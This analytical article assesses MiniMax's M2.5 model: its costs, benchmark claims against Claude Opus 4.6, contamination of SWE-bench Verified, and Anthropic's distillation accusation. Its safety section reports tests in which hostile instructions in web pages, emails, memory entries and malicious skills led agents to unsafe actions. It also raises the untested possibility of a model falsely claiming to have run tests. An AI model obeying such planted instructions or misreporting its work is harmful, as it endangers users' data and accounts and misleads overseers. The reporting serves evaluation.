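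MiniMax also wrote that $10,000 would keep four copies of M2.5 running for a year. At $0.30 an hour, four copies cost $10,512 a year, so the $10,000 figure is for the slower version and again allows for very little input.

### Cost compared with Claude Opus 4.6

MiniMax compared M2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Opus took 22.9 minutes per task on SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly as long as M2.5. MiniMax said M2.5 cost 10% as much per task, but it didn't publish either cost in dollars or say whether it had counted caching.

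Three outside groups measured the cost difference between M2.5 and Opus. On its own set of software tasks, OpenHands found M2.5 about 13 times cheaper. Vals AI and SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that uses recent GitHub issues, published costs for each model.

| Source | M2.5 per task | Opus 4.6 per task | M2.5 as a share of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | not published | not published | 10% |
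| SWE-rebench, February issues | $0.13 | $1.12 | 12% |
| Vals AI | $0.46 | $1.22 | 38% |

Vals AI's figure differs mainly because of caching. Its M2.1 runs used 1.44 million tokens per task, which would cost $0.43 at the full input price, and Vals AI lists $0.44. M2.5's cost is nearly the same. Opus used 1.20 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at Anthropic's full input price of $5 per million, yet Vals AI lists only $1.22. Vals AI seems to have benefited from caching for Opus but not for MiniMax's models. Anyone who uses M2.5 through a service without caching would also pay the full input price.

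SWE-rebench used caching for both models, and about 90% of M2.5's tokens and 93% of Opus's came from the cache. M2.5 used 2.33 million tokens per problem, 79% more than Opus, but cost about a ninth as much. Without caching, M2.5 would have cost about $0.70 per problem instead of $0.13. Opus solved more of the problems, so dividing cost by success rate narrows the gap slightly, to $0.24 per solved problem for M2.5 and $1.72 for Opus, about seven times as much.

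The harness can change the cost by more than this. Opus cost $1.12 per problem in SWE-rebench's own harness but $4.91 in Claude Code, where it used more than twice as many tokens. MiniMax ran its SWE-bench tests in Claude Code, so its 10% figure may not hold for a developer who uses a different harness with each model.

Opus was slightly faster than M2.5 in Vals AI's tests, taking 5 minutes 51 seconds per task compared with 6 minutes 43 seconds. Artificial Analysis found that M2.5 took a median of 21.4 seconds to begin its answer, including its initial reasoning, across the companies serving the model, compared with 18.3 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. Those companies run M2.5 on their own hardware, so customers may not get the 100 tokens per second that MiniMax advertised.

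## MiniMax's own scores on coding and agent tasks

MiniMax's price comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 matters only if M2.5 can do the same work. MiniMax gave three scores near the start of the launch post to show that it could: 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 51.3% on Multi-SWE-bench and 76.3% on BrowseComp. It called M2.5 "SOTA" (state of the art) in coding, tool use, search and office work. Three months later, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compared the two models on 23 benchmarks, and Opus scored higher on 21.

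### Coding

MiniMax used Claude Code as the harness for its main coding tests and averaged several runs of each.

| Benchmark | Task | What decides the score | Runs | M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair 500 issues in Python projects | The project's tests | 4 | 80.2 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Repair issues in other languages | The project's tests | 4 | 51.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder repairs in professional-grade projects | The project's tests | 4 | 55.4 |
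| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete 89 command-line tasks | Tests of the result | 4 | 51.7 |
| VIBE-Pro | Build whole applications | An agent that tries them out | 3 | 54.2 |

The first four benchmarks are public, so other people can run M2.5 on the same tasks. VIBE-Pro is an internal benchmark that MiniMax made as a harder version of VIBE, which it used for M2.1. The agent that checks the applications also runs in Claude Code. MiniMax said M2.5 performed on par with Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6.

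MiniMax described M2.5 as especially strong in multilingual coding, and it scored 51.3 on Multi-SWE-bench, compared with 50.3 for Opus 4.6. But M2.5 improved on M2.1 much more in Python, gaining 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual (from 72.5 to 74.1).

### What a lead of less than a point can show

A score on 500 issues is an estimate of how often M2.5 would solve issues of this kind, and another 500 would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. If p is the share of issues solved and n is the number of issues, it is

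SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.802 × 0.198 / 500 ) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 76.7 to 83.7.

Averaging four runs reduces this uncertainty only slightly, because every run uses the same issues. Suppose M2.5 always solves 350 of the 500 issues, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, for an average of 80%. The standard error is then 1.8 points for one run and 1.6 for the average of four. With an unlimited number of runs, it would still be 1.5.

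MiniMax also ran the test in two other harnesses and presented both results as wins for M2.5. In Droid, M2.5 scored 79.7 and Opus 4.6 scored 78.9. In OpenCode, M2.5 scored 76.1 and Opus 4.6 scored 75.9. The test has 500 issues, so M2.5 led by four issues in Droid and one in OpenCode.

Both models attempted the same issues, so the comparison depends only on those that one model solved and the other didn't. MiniMax hasn't published results for individual issues, but suppose that in Droid the models differed on 50, with M2.5 alone solving 27 and Opus alone solving 23. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about two times in three. The standard error of the difference would be √50 / 500, or 1.4 points, so the lead would have to reach about 2.8 points, or 14 issues, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

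The scores are good evidence that the two models performed about equally well on this test, but they can't show which was better. Matching Opus is a strong result for a model that costs much less to run.

The choice of harness affected scores more than the choice of model. M2.5 scored 3.6 points lower in OpenCode than in Droid, and Opus scored 3.0 points lower. *MiniMax M2.5 Highlights*, a post on the blog of the software vendor iWeaver, lists M2.1's scores in the same harnesses, which show how much M2.5 improved on M2.1 in each.

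| Harness | M2.1 | M2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0 | 80.2 | 6.2 |
| Droid | 71.3 | 79.7 | 8.4 |
| OpenCode | 72.0 | 76.1 | 4.1 |

M2.5 improved in all three, so its lead over M2.1 is much better established than its lead over Opus. It gained the least in OpenCode, so training in the "OpenCode Agent" doesn't seem to have inflated its score there. It gained the most in Droid, which supports MiniMax's claim that the model's abilities carry over to unfamiliar harnesses.

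### Search, tool use and office work

The table shows M2.5's scores on tests of other agent work. The Wide Search and RISE scores come from the May report. MiniMax doesn't say how many runs it made for any of the five scores.

| Benchmark | Task | What decides the score | M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find a fact that is hard to locate on the web | Match with the known answer | 76.3 |
| Wide Search | Collect many facts about a subject | Match with a reference table | 70.3 |
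| RISE | Answer experts' questions using complex websites | Not stated | 50.2 |
| BFCL multi-turn | Call functions over several turns of a conversation | State of the system afterwards | 76.8 |
| GDPval-MM | Produce office documents | A model's comparison of two attempts | 59.0 |

BrowseComp, Wide Search and BFCL are public, while RISE and GDPval-MM are internal. MiniMax used the harness from the *WebExplorer* study for the three search tests. It added an agent-controlled browser for RISE because experts spend most of their research time inside websites rather than on search results pages. At launch, MiniMax wrote that M2.5 "excels at expert-level search tasks". In the May report, M2.5 had the lowest RISE score of the five models tested, and Opus 4.6 scored 68.5.

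BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In its multi-turn part, a user might ask an assistant to book a flight and then, two messages later, to move it to Friday. The assistant has to call the right functions in the right order and remember which booking the user means. According to LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn*, the benchmark checks the state of the system after the calls. Here, it would check that the booking is now for Friday, so the assistant would not get credit just for saying it had moved the flight.

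By MiniMax's figures, M2.5 scored more than 13 points above Opus 4.6 and 39 above M2.1 on the multi-turn part of BFCL. These are very large differences, but MiniMax doesn't describe the harness and published no scores for the rest of BFCL. LLM Stats also ranks M2.5 first, but its list has only two models.

For office work, MiniMax took tasks from GDPval and used a language model to compare two attempts at each one. Each comparison covers the whole trajectory as well as the finished document, and results in a win, a tie or a loss. M2.5's score of 59.0 is its average win rate, so it depends on the other models in the comparison and doesn't measure how many of its documents were good enough to use.

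Shah reported that M2.5's predecessor scored 24.6 on this test and Opus 4.6 scored 73.5. The launch post's text gives only M2.5's score. The other two scores probably come from its bar chart, which compares M2.5 with M2.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

The three win rates are consistent with each other if MiniMax compared each of the six models with all the others and counted a tie as half a win. The six rates would then average 50% and add up to 300. The three reported rates add up to 157.1, leaving a plausible average of 47.6% for the other three models. This can't confirm the figures, because MiniMax hasn't explained how it chose the opponents or counted ties. If the figures are right, M2.5 was a large improvement on M2.1 but clearly behind Opus, a gap that MiniMax's summary of "an average win rate of 59.0%" doesn't mention. Artificial Analysis also found an improvement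 on its own version of GDPval, rating M2.5 at 1215 and M2.1 at 1079.

MEWC, another internal test, uses 179 problems from Excel competitions held between 2021 and 2026. Software compares the agent's answer cells with the correct ones, so the score doesn't depend on a model's grading. For the May report, MiniMax selected 100 hard problems from the same competitions. M2.5 scored 49.8 on these, compared with 62.0 for Opus 4.6 and 42.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

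### How the set-up can change a score

MiniMax replaced Claude Code's standard system prompt for SWE-bench Verified and the related repair tests, but did not say what the new prompt contained. Adding an instruction to reproduce each bug before editing the code, for example, could raise the score without any change to the model. iWeaver reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 81.42% on SWE-bench Verified after Anthropic adjusted the prompt, which was higher than its usual result, averaged over 25 runs.

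Someone who connects M2.5 to Claude Code will normally get the standard prompt, so their results may differ. The Droid and OpenCode scores are closer to ordinary use in this respect, because MiniMax kept those harnesses' default prompts. The SWE-bench team used one system prompt for all models in its own February comparison. Willison considers this important for a fair comparison, but notes that this approach doesn't measure what a better prompt or harness could add.

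For Terminal-Bench, MiniMax changed some of the Dockerfiles, the instructions that build each task's container, to correct faults in the problems. This can make a test fairer. If a Dockerfile leaves out a program that every solution needs, no agent can pass the task, however capable its model is. But MiniMax didn't list the tasks it changed or publish a score for the original versions, so nobody can tell how much the corrections raised its score.

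MiniMax also gave every task eight processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, basic tools and a two-hour limit. With fewer cores or less time, an agent might fail because a large program was still compiling. MiniMax retried tasks when a run ended with an empty response, but not when it exceeded the time limit. Most of these choices would tend to raise M2.5's score compared with a run of the public benchmark under stricter limits.

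On BrowseComp, MiniMax discarded the agent's history whenever the context passed 30% of the window, or about 57,600 tokens. The agent then started over with the question but none of its findings. This can help an agent that has spent 50,000 tokens researching the wrong person or decade. If each start had a 40% chance of finding the answer before reaching the limit, the agent would find it within three starts in 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of cases.

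The real effect is probably smaller, because some questions are hard on every attempt and the agent sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of starting again. MiniMax labelled the score "with context management" but didn't publish M2.5's score without it. M2 scored 44.0 in a test where it kept its earlier reasoning, so part of the 32-point improvement may come from the change of method.

The judge model in GDPval-MM is another source of uncertainty, because MiniMax doesn't name it or report how often people agreed with it. Language models often favour long, well-organised answers, and this judge also assesses the agent's working. MiniMax rewarded the M2 models in training for well-structured reasoning between actions, so a judge that favours such reasoning could rate M2.5's attempt higher even when the two documents were equally useful.

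VIBE-Pro has a similar problem, since its verifying agent works much like the one MiniMax used to select training examples. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect because both benchmarks are internal.

### The comparison with Opus 4.6 in May

The table shows some of the May results, in order from M2.5's largest lead to its largest deficit.

| Benchmark | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
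| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 72.0 | 53.1 | +18.9 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 51.3 | 50.3 | +1.0 |
| VIBE-Pro | 54.2 | 55.6 | −1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | −1.9 |
| BrowseComp | 76.3 | 84.0 | −7.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | −13.7 |
| NL2Repo (building a project from a description) | 26.6 | 43.7 | −17.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.0 | 36.7 | −17.7 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | 33.8 | 69.0 | −35.2 |

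M2.5 came close to Opus on tests that involve repairing existing code, a task it was trained on extensively. It did much worse on NL2Repo, which requires the agent to build an entire code project from a written description. It was also 16 points behind Opus on HyperTask, an internal test in which each application has about 100 separate requirements.

VIBE-Pro doesn't fit this pattern, because it also involves building applications from scratch, yet M2.5 nearly matched Opus on it. Its applications may be less demanding than those in the other two tests, or training with a similar verifier may have helped M2.5 more on VIBE-Pro than it would on applications in general.

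M2.5's size probably didn't cause its weakness on NL2Repo. M2.7, which is no larger, scored 13 points higher, and MiniMax attributes the gain to new training data made from whole projects.

Finance Modeling Pro, another internal test, has the largest gap in the May report. The agent researches a company or deal and builds a financial model in Excel, which MiniMax scores against criteria written by experts. At launch, MiniMax said M2.5 had improved significantly at financial modelling. That could be true, since MiniMax was comparing M2.5 with its predecessors, but M2.5 scored less than half as much as Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more expensive model, scored 35.6, only slightly higher than M2.5.

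The Terminal-Bench comparison is less certain than it looks in the table. The launch post describes a test in Claude Code, while the May report describes one in Terminus-2, another harness, using a corrected set of tasks that Zhipu had published. M2.5 scores 51.7 in both. It is more likely that MiniMax reused the launch score than that two harnesses produced the same average by coincidence. MiniMax also says it took some competitors' scores from their makers' reports, so M2.5 and Opus may have been tested under different conditions. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the 13.7-point gap between them amounts to about 12 tasks. Opus was probably better, but the size of its lead is unclear.

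Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and M2.5 answered them without tools. MiniMax's appendix already showed this weakness at launch. It listed M2.5 at 19.4, slightly below its predecessor M2.1 at 22.2, and Opus 4.6 at 30.7. By May, the gap with Opus had grown from 11.3 points to 17.7, almost entirely because MiniMax's figure for Opus rose by six points. MiniMax used Opus in its strongest reasoning mode in May and may not have done so in February.

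Most of M2.5's other weaknesses were harder to see at launch. The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* reported that M2.5 led or matched the top competitors on most of the eight benchmarks in MiniMax's main chart. The chart did not include Terminal-Bench, and MiniMax didn't mention NL2Repo in the post. The Decoder also reported that M2.5 beat Claude on BrowseComp, but in the May figures M2.5 was well behind Opus 4.6.

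M2.5 looks weaker in MiniMax's May report than it did in February, mostly because the tests are different. The model hadn't changed, and its scores on Multi-SWE-bench and BrowseComp are identical in the two documents. The May table omits SWE-bench Verified and BFCL, two of M2.5's best results, and adds several long tasks on which it did badly. In February, MiniMax had a commercial reason to choose tests that favoured M2.5. It wrote the May report to present M2.7, with M2.5 as the older model for comparison, so it then had a reason to choose tests on which M2.7 had improved.

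MiniMax also says in the May report that the series improved from M2 to M2.5 and again to M2.7 on all 11 benchmarks for which it had scores from the three models. The comparison omits M2.1. One of the 11 is Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across many applications. M2.1 scored 43.5 on it in December, while the May report gives M2.5 only 38.3. The test conditions may have changed, since M2's score also differs by about two points between the two sets of results. Unless that explains the drop, M2.5 was worse than M2.1 at these tasks.

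## Tests by outsiders

### The SWE-bench team's February run

In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran the leading models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using its own small harness, mini-swe-agent, and the same system prompt for every model. M2.5 solved 75.8%, according to the results Willison posted on 19 February. It tied for second with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6%, one issue fewer than M2.5, while GLM-5 solved 72.8% and Kimi K2.5 71.4%.

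The comparison with Opus 4.6 may make M2.5 look better than it is. The team's chart labels M2.5 and most of the other models "high reasoning", but not Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 ran with less reasoning, that could also explain why it finished behind its predecessor.

M2.5's score was 4.4 points, or 22 issues, below the 80.2 that MiniMax had announced a week earlier. The difference in harness could easily account for this. MiniMax had used Claude Code with its own system prompt, and in MiniMax's tests M2.1 scored seven points lower in mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code. Opus 4.6 also did worse in the team's run than in MiniMax's Droid test, where it had scored 78.9.

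There is no standard correction for the harness, because some models depend on it much more than others. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists results for the same models in several harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0 in SWE-agent, a fuller harness, and 68.4 in mini-swe-agent, while Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 and 77.8. Two testers can also get different results from the same model in the same harness, for example because they use different versions or limits. The list has M2.1 at 70.4 in mini-swe-agent, where MiniMax had measured 67.0. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, made major upgrades to its harness that February, so its graph now leaves out older results by default.

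The February run therefore gives little reason to doubt MiniMax's score, and it supports the claim that M2.5 was about as good as Opus on this benchmark. But by then there were serious doubts about the benchmark itself.

### How models can know the answers

Contamination means that a model saw a test's problems or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it. All 500 of its issues come from 12 public Python projects, and 231 come from the web framework Django. AI companies train their models on public code, and any recent copy of Django already contains the fixes, many of which are also described in its release notes. Anyone can also download the benchmark, which is a file of about two megabytes.

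Removing Git from the test environments, as MiniMax did for M2, can't stop a model from remembering a fix.

On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that leading models had memorized some of the fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every issue in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per issue and could change its approach depending on the replies. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some issues. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's comment from another fix word for word.

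In the SWE-bench team's run, one of those two models finished ahead of M2.5 and the other finished level with it. OpenAI didn't question M2.5. MiniMax gave code extra weight in pre-training, so it probably trained M2.5 on the same projects, but that is a guess based on how companies usually train models.

Remembering a fix helps most when the tests check for things the issue doesn't specify. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue. A model that has seen pylint's later code may well pick the right name. OpenAI audited 138 often-failed issues and found that 35.5% had tests that required details like this, and 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the issue. With other faults included, about 82 of the 138 were extremely difficult or impossible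 to solve as written.

Newer models solve most of the 82 faulty issues anyway. Claude Opus 5 tops Vals AI's now-archived *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* with 97% in mini-swe-agent. That leaves 15 failures, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty issues. It may have remembered the missing details or be good at guessing what a project's developers would have called something.

M2.5 failed 121 issues in the SWE-bench team's run, so it could have failed all 82 faulty ones and still scored 75.8%. The score alone is therefore no evidence of contamination, though M2.5 could still have reproduced fixes for ordinary issues from its training data.

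OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it had questioned models to check for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. MiniMax reported that M2.5 also scored within two points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

### Results on new issues

SWE-rebench collects recent issues from GitHub, because a model can't have memorised a fix written after it was trained. It runs the models it compares in the same harness and tests each one repeatedly, because reporting only the best run would overstate a model's ability.

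The table compares M2.5 with three rivals on old and new issues. The January figures for M2.5, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 come from a summary by AI-Radar (2026), and the other new-issue figures from SWE-rebench. The last column counts the issues each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) | New issues, January (48) | New issues, February (57) | February, at least once in five |
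|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 75.8 | 39.6 | 54.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 42.1 | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 37.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

M2.5 matched Opus on the old issues but was 12 points behind it on the January issues and 11 points behind on the February ones. GLM-5 also beat it in both months. In February M2.5 came 23rd of 34 entries, although four of those were commercial coding agents running in their own harnesses.

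M2.5 was also less consistent than Opus. In February it solved 54.6% of the issues on an average attempt and 63.2% in at least one attempt, a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 4.9 for Opus. A single run of M2.5 is therefore more likely to fail on an issue that it would solve on another attempt.

Every model in the table, including Opus, scored lower on the new issues. A low score on them doesn't in itself show that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new issues may be harder. They also come from a much wider range of software, with 46 projects represented in the 57 February issues.

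The difference between the models' losses is more informative. M2.5's score fell 21 points from SWE-bench Verified to the February issues, while the other three models' scores fell 10 to 13. Contamination could explain this if M2.5 relied more on memorised fixes than the others did. But MiniMax trained M2.5 on so many pull requests that it could also have become very good at repairing well-known Python projects without memorising any answers. Training on a stronger model's runs, which Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing, might produce a similar pattern.

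The samples are also small. M2.5's deficit to Opus is about six issues in each month. SWE-rebench gives M2.5's February score a margin of about two points either way, but this covers only variation between runs. The choice of issues adds a standard error of about 6.6 points. The gap to Opus is fairly believable because it appeared in two separate months. Whether M2.5 is better than Kimi K2.5 is unclear, since M2.5 was slightly ahead in January and behind in February. Both models scored lower on SWE-rebench in January than on SWE-bench Verified, and M2.5's drop was only about three points larger than Kimi's.

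OpenAI showed that Gemini 3 Flash, which tied with M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, had memorized at least one fix. Its score of only 52.5 on February's new issues also suggests contamination, but it scored 57.6 on December's new issues, slightly ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which is hard to explain if it relies on memory.

### Could the harness explain the gap?

M2.5 may score lower on SWE-rebench because the harness and prompt don't suit it. SWE-rebench limits the context to 128,000 tokens, about two-thirds of what M2.5 can use. It keeps earlier reasoning in the context for OpenAI's models, but doesn't mention doing so for MiniMax's. If it removed M2.5's earlier reasoning, M2.5 was at a disadvantage, though doing this to M2 lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by only about two points.

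SWE-rebench's own changes show how much the rules might affect scores. For February, it stopped giving models worked demonstrations and dropped an 80-step limit. For some tasks, it also began to supply the names of functions that the tests call, which removes the kind of unfairness in the pylint example. All four models in the table then scored between 14 and 21 points higher than in January. The issues had also changed, so the new rules may account for only part of the increase.

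The harness is a good explanation for the difference between MiniMax's 80.2 and the SWE-bench team's 75.8. It is less convincing for the new issues, because M2.5 kept up with Opus in the SWE-bench team's harness, which is very simple and isn't MiniMax's either. The harness can explain the results on the new issues only if something particular to SWE-rebench's set-up hurts M2.5 more than Opus. It would help to run both models on old and new issues of similar difficulty in one harness, and to question M2.5 about the old fixes the way OpenAI questioned its three models.

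### General ability and guessing

Artificial Analysis published its results for M2.5 on 13 February and called the model an incremental upgrade. It scored 42 on the firm's Intelligence Index, two points more than M2.1. GLM-5 scored 50 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47. (M2's score of 61 in October came from an earlier version of the index and isn't comparable.)

Most of the improvement was in agent work. On the firm's combined measure of agent ability, M2.5 scored 56 and M2.1 scored 47. On the firm's version of GDPval, M2.5 was rated 136 points above M2.1. On the scale used for chess ratings, that lead would mean M2.5 wins about 69% of direct comparisons. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were the only open-weight models rated higher.

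Some outside results closely match MiniMax's own. Design for Online's *MiniMax*, a page that republishes scores from Artificial Analysis, lists M2.5 at 71.6 on IFBench and 19.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, both within half a point of MiniMax's May figures. Neither test uses a coding harness, which removes one reason for testers' scores to differ.

M2.5 got worse at admitting when it didn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining isn't penalized. M2.5 got 25% of the questions right and 66% wrong, and declined 9%, for a score of −41. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined the rest.

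M2.1 had scored −30, with 22 right answers, 52 wrong ones and 26 refusals out of 100. M2.5 therefore knew slightly more but guessed far more often, giving almost five extra wrong answers for each extra right one. An agent that can search the web or open the documentation can look up facts instead of guessing. The risk is greater when it relies on memory, because it may, for example, call a library function that doesn't exist.

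M2.5 guessed a lot even by the standards of early 2026, probably because of its later training and not its size. The next version, M2.7, is no larger, but it gave wrong answers to only 34% of the questions it didn't get right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The figure was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Developers' experience

The most detailed account from people who used M2.5 on working software comes from OpenHands, and it is mostly favourable. The team gave the model several jobs:

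- It read the review comments on a pull request through GitHub's programming interface, fixed the problems and marked the comments as resolved.
- It went through all the open pull requests in a project and assigned each to a suitable reviewer, using the record of who had last changed each line of code.
- It found out why a web application wasn't displaying properly and repaired it.

M2.5 finished every job the team tried, though some took a little back-and-forth. The team considered these jobs a harder test than a single bug fix, because earlier open models often fixed bugs well but did poorly on tasks that involve outside services. The most worrying mistake was the push to the wrong branch, which could put unfinished code where colleagues are working if the developer isn't watching.

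OpenHands also ran M2.5 on its own index, which averages scores on five kinds of work: fixing issues, building new applications, building web interfaces, writing tests and gathering information. M2.5 came fourth, behind two Claude Opus models and GPT-5.2 Codex, and was the first open-weight model to beat Claude Sonnet in the team's recent tests. Missing answer tags lowered its score for gathering information. It did especially well at building new applications, but in MiniMax's later results it was far behind Opus on two long tests of building software from scratch. The results may differ because OpenHands used smaller projects.

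The team was not fully independent of MiniMax. It had early access to the model, and MiniMax let it offer M2.5 free on its cloud service for a limited time. It did report mistakes the model made, but had little time to find more before publishing on 12 February.

Others were more cautious. mlabonne (2026) thought that M2.5 wasn't consistent enough for production work, but based this mainly on the mistakes OpenHands had described. The newsletter Latent Space collected early reactions, including a Chinese review that found M2.5 usable for work over many turns and more stable than M2.1. Another reviewer rated it close to Claude Sonnet for coding, but no better. The newsletter's summary doesn't include the tasks these opinions were based on.

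The Chinese review also reported that M2.5 used nearly twice as many tokens as Sonnet in one comparison, but this doesn't seem to be true in general. On SWE-rebench's February issues, M2.5 used about 11% more tokens per problem than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly fewer than Sonnet 4.5.

### Safety tests

An agent that can send email or run commands can do damage if someone tricks it. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models for this weakness, using the same agent software, OpenClaw, for the main comparison. Each task ran in a sealed container with working tools and made-up data, such as an inbox or a bank account.

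The tasks covered five sources of danger. In the first, the user openly asks for something harmful. In the next three, the user's request is innocent, but there are hostile instructions in a web page or email, a harmful rule in the agent's stored memory, or malicious code hidden in an add-on "skill". In the last, there is no attacker, but the request is vague or urgent, and the agent has to notice that it should ask before doing something irreversible, such as deleting files.

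| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Danger recognised | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 43.6% | 29.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 42.4% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 58.5% |

M2.5 had more than three times as many unsafe outcomes as Opus. It had fewer than Kimi K2.5 but recognised the danger less often. Some of its safe results may therefore have been luck, for instance because it failed at a harmful step or never reached it. Li and colleagues warn that a model which avoids harm without noticing the attack may fail against a more persistent attacker.

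Nearly all the tasks were designed to provoke harm, so the 43.6% does not estimate how often M2.5 causes harm in ordinary use. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks, since each of the five groups counts equally. Across all 12 models, hostile instructions in outside content led to unsafe outcomes 9% of the time on average, compared with 62% for malicious skills, the most dangerous group. Users who never install skills from strangers avoid that group.

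Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every run, including its own. Li and colleagues chose it because it had agreed most closely with human judges in a small trial. It may have favoured its own way of handling a threat, though it had a record of each agent's actions, and the gap between it and M2.5 is very large. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of M2.5 with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 in the same way.

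In November, *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reported that plainly worded malicious instructions never succeeded against M2.5, but disguised ones succeeded in up to half of the runs. GLM-5.2 resisted the disguised instructions much better.

Neither study was designed to measure whether M2.5 deceives its users, for example by claiming to have run tests when it hadn't. This is worth testing because M2.5's training rewarded speed, which could discourage checking.

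MiniMax included no safety assessment in M2.5's launch post. The evaluation in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* covers coding, office and search work, reasoning, and knowledge, but not safety. This leaves much of the safety testing to the companies that deploy the model. Those that run the weights on their own machines also can't rely on any filters MiniMax may apply to its own service.

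## Anthropic's accusation of distillation

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after MiniMax announced M2.5, Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of covertly using Claude to train their models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

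Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Anthropic says the companies got around this by using proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data collection with requests from unrelated customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes such services operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. The services keep prices low partly by using stolen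 credentials and by selling users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

### Whether the accusation concerns M2.5

Anthropic says MiniMax targeted agentic coding, tool use and orchestration (coordinating several tools or agents). MiniMax advertised much the same abilities in M2.5. Anthropic also says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and followed it through to the launch, so the model must have been out by 23 February. Anthropic doesn't name the model. M2.5 is the most obvious candidate, but M2.1, released in December, also fits. Even if the campaign was for M2.1, MiniMax could have reused the data for M2.5.

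When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't name this model either. If it was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, a week before M2.5, MiniMax would have had very little time to train M2.5 on its outputs. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, a month before M2.1 and more than 11 weeks before M2.5.

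### The evidence

Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. For MiniMax, it cited request metadata, unspecified "infrastructure indicators", and a match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public product roadmap. It gave more specific evidence for the other two companies, saying it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms, but it didn't say whether this included MiniMax's.

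Anthropic didn't publish account records, dates or any of MiniMax's prompts. It included one sample prompt, which approximates those it had seen and isn't linked to a particular company. Publishing more could have helped others avoid detection, but without those details outsiders can't check the figure of 13 million exchanges or find out how many of them MiniMax used for training. Anthropic also competes with MiniMax, and it used the accusation to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

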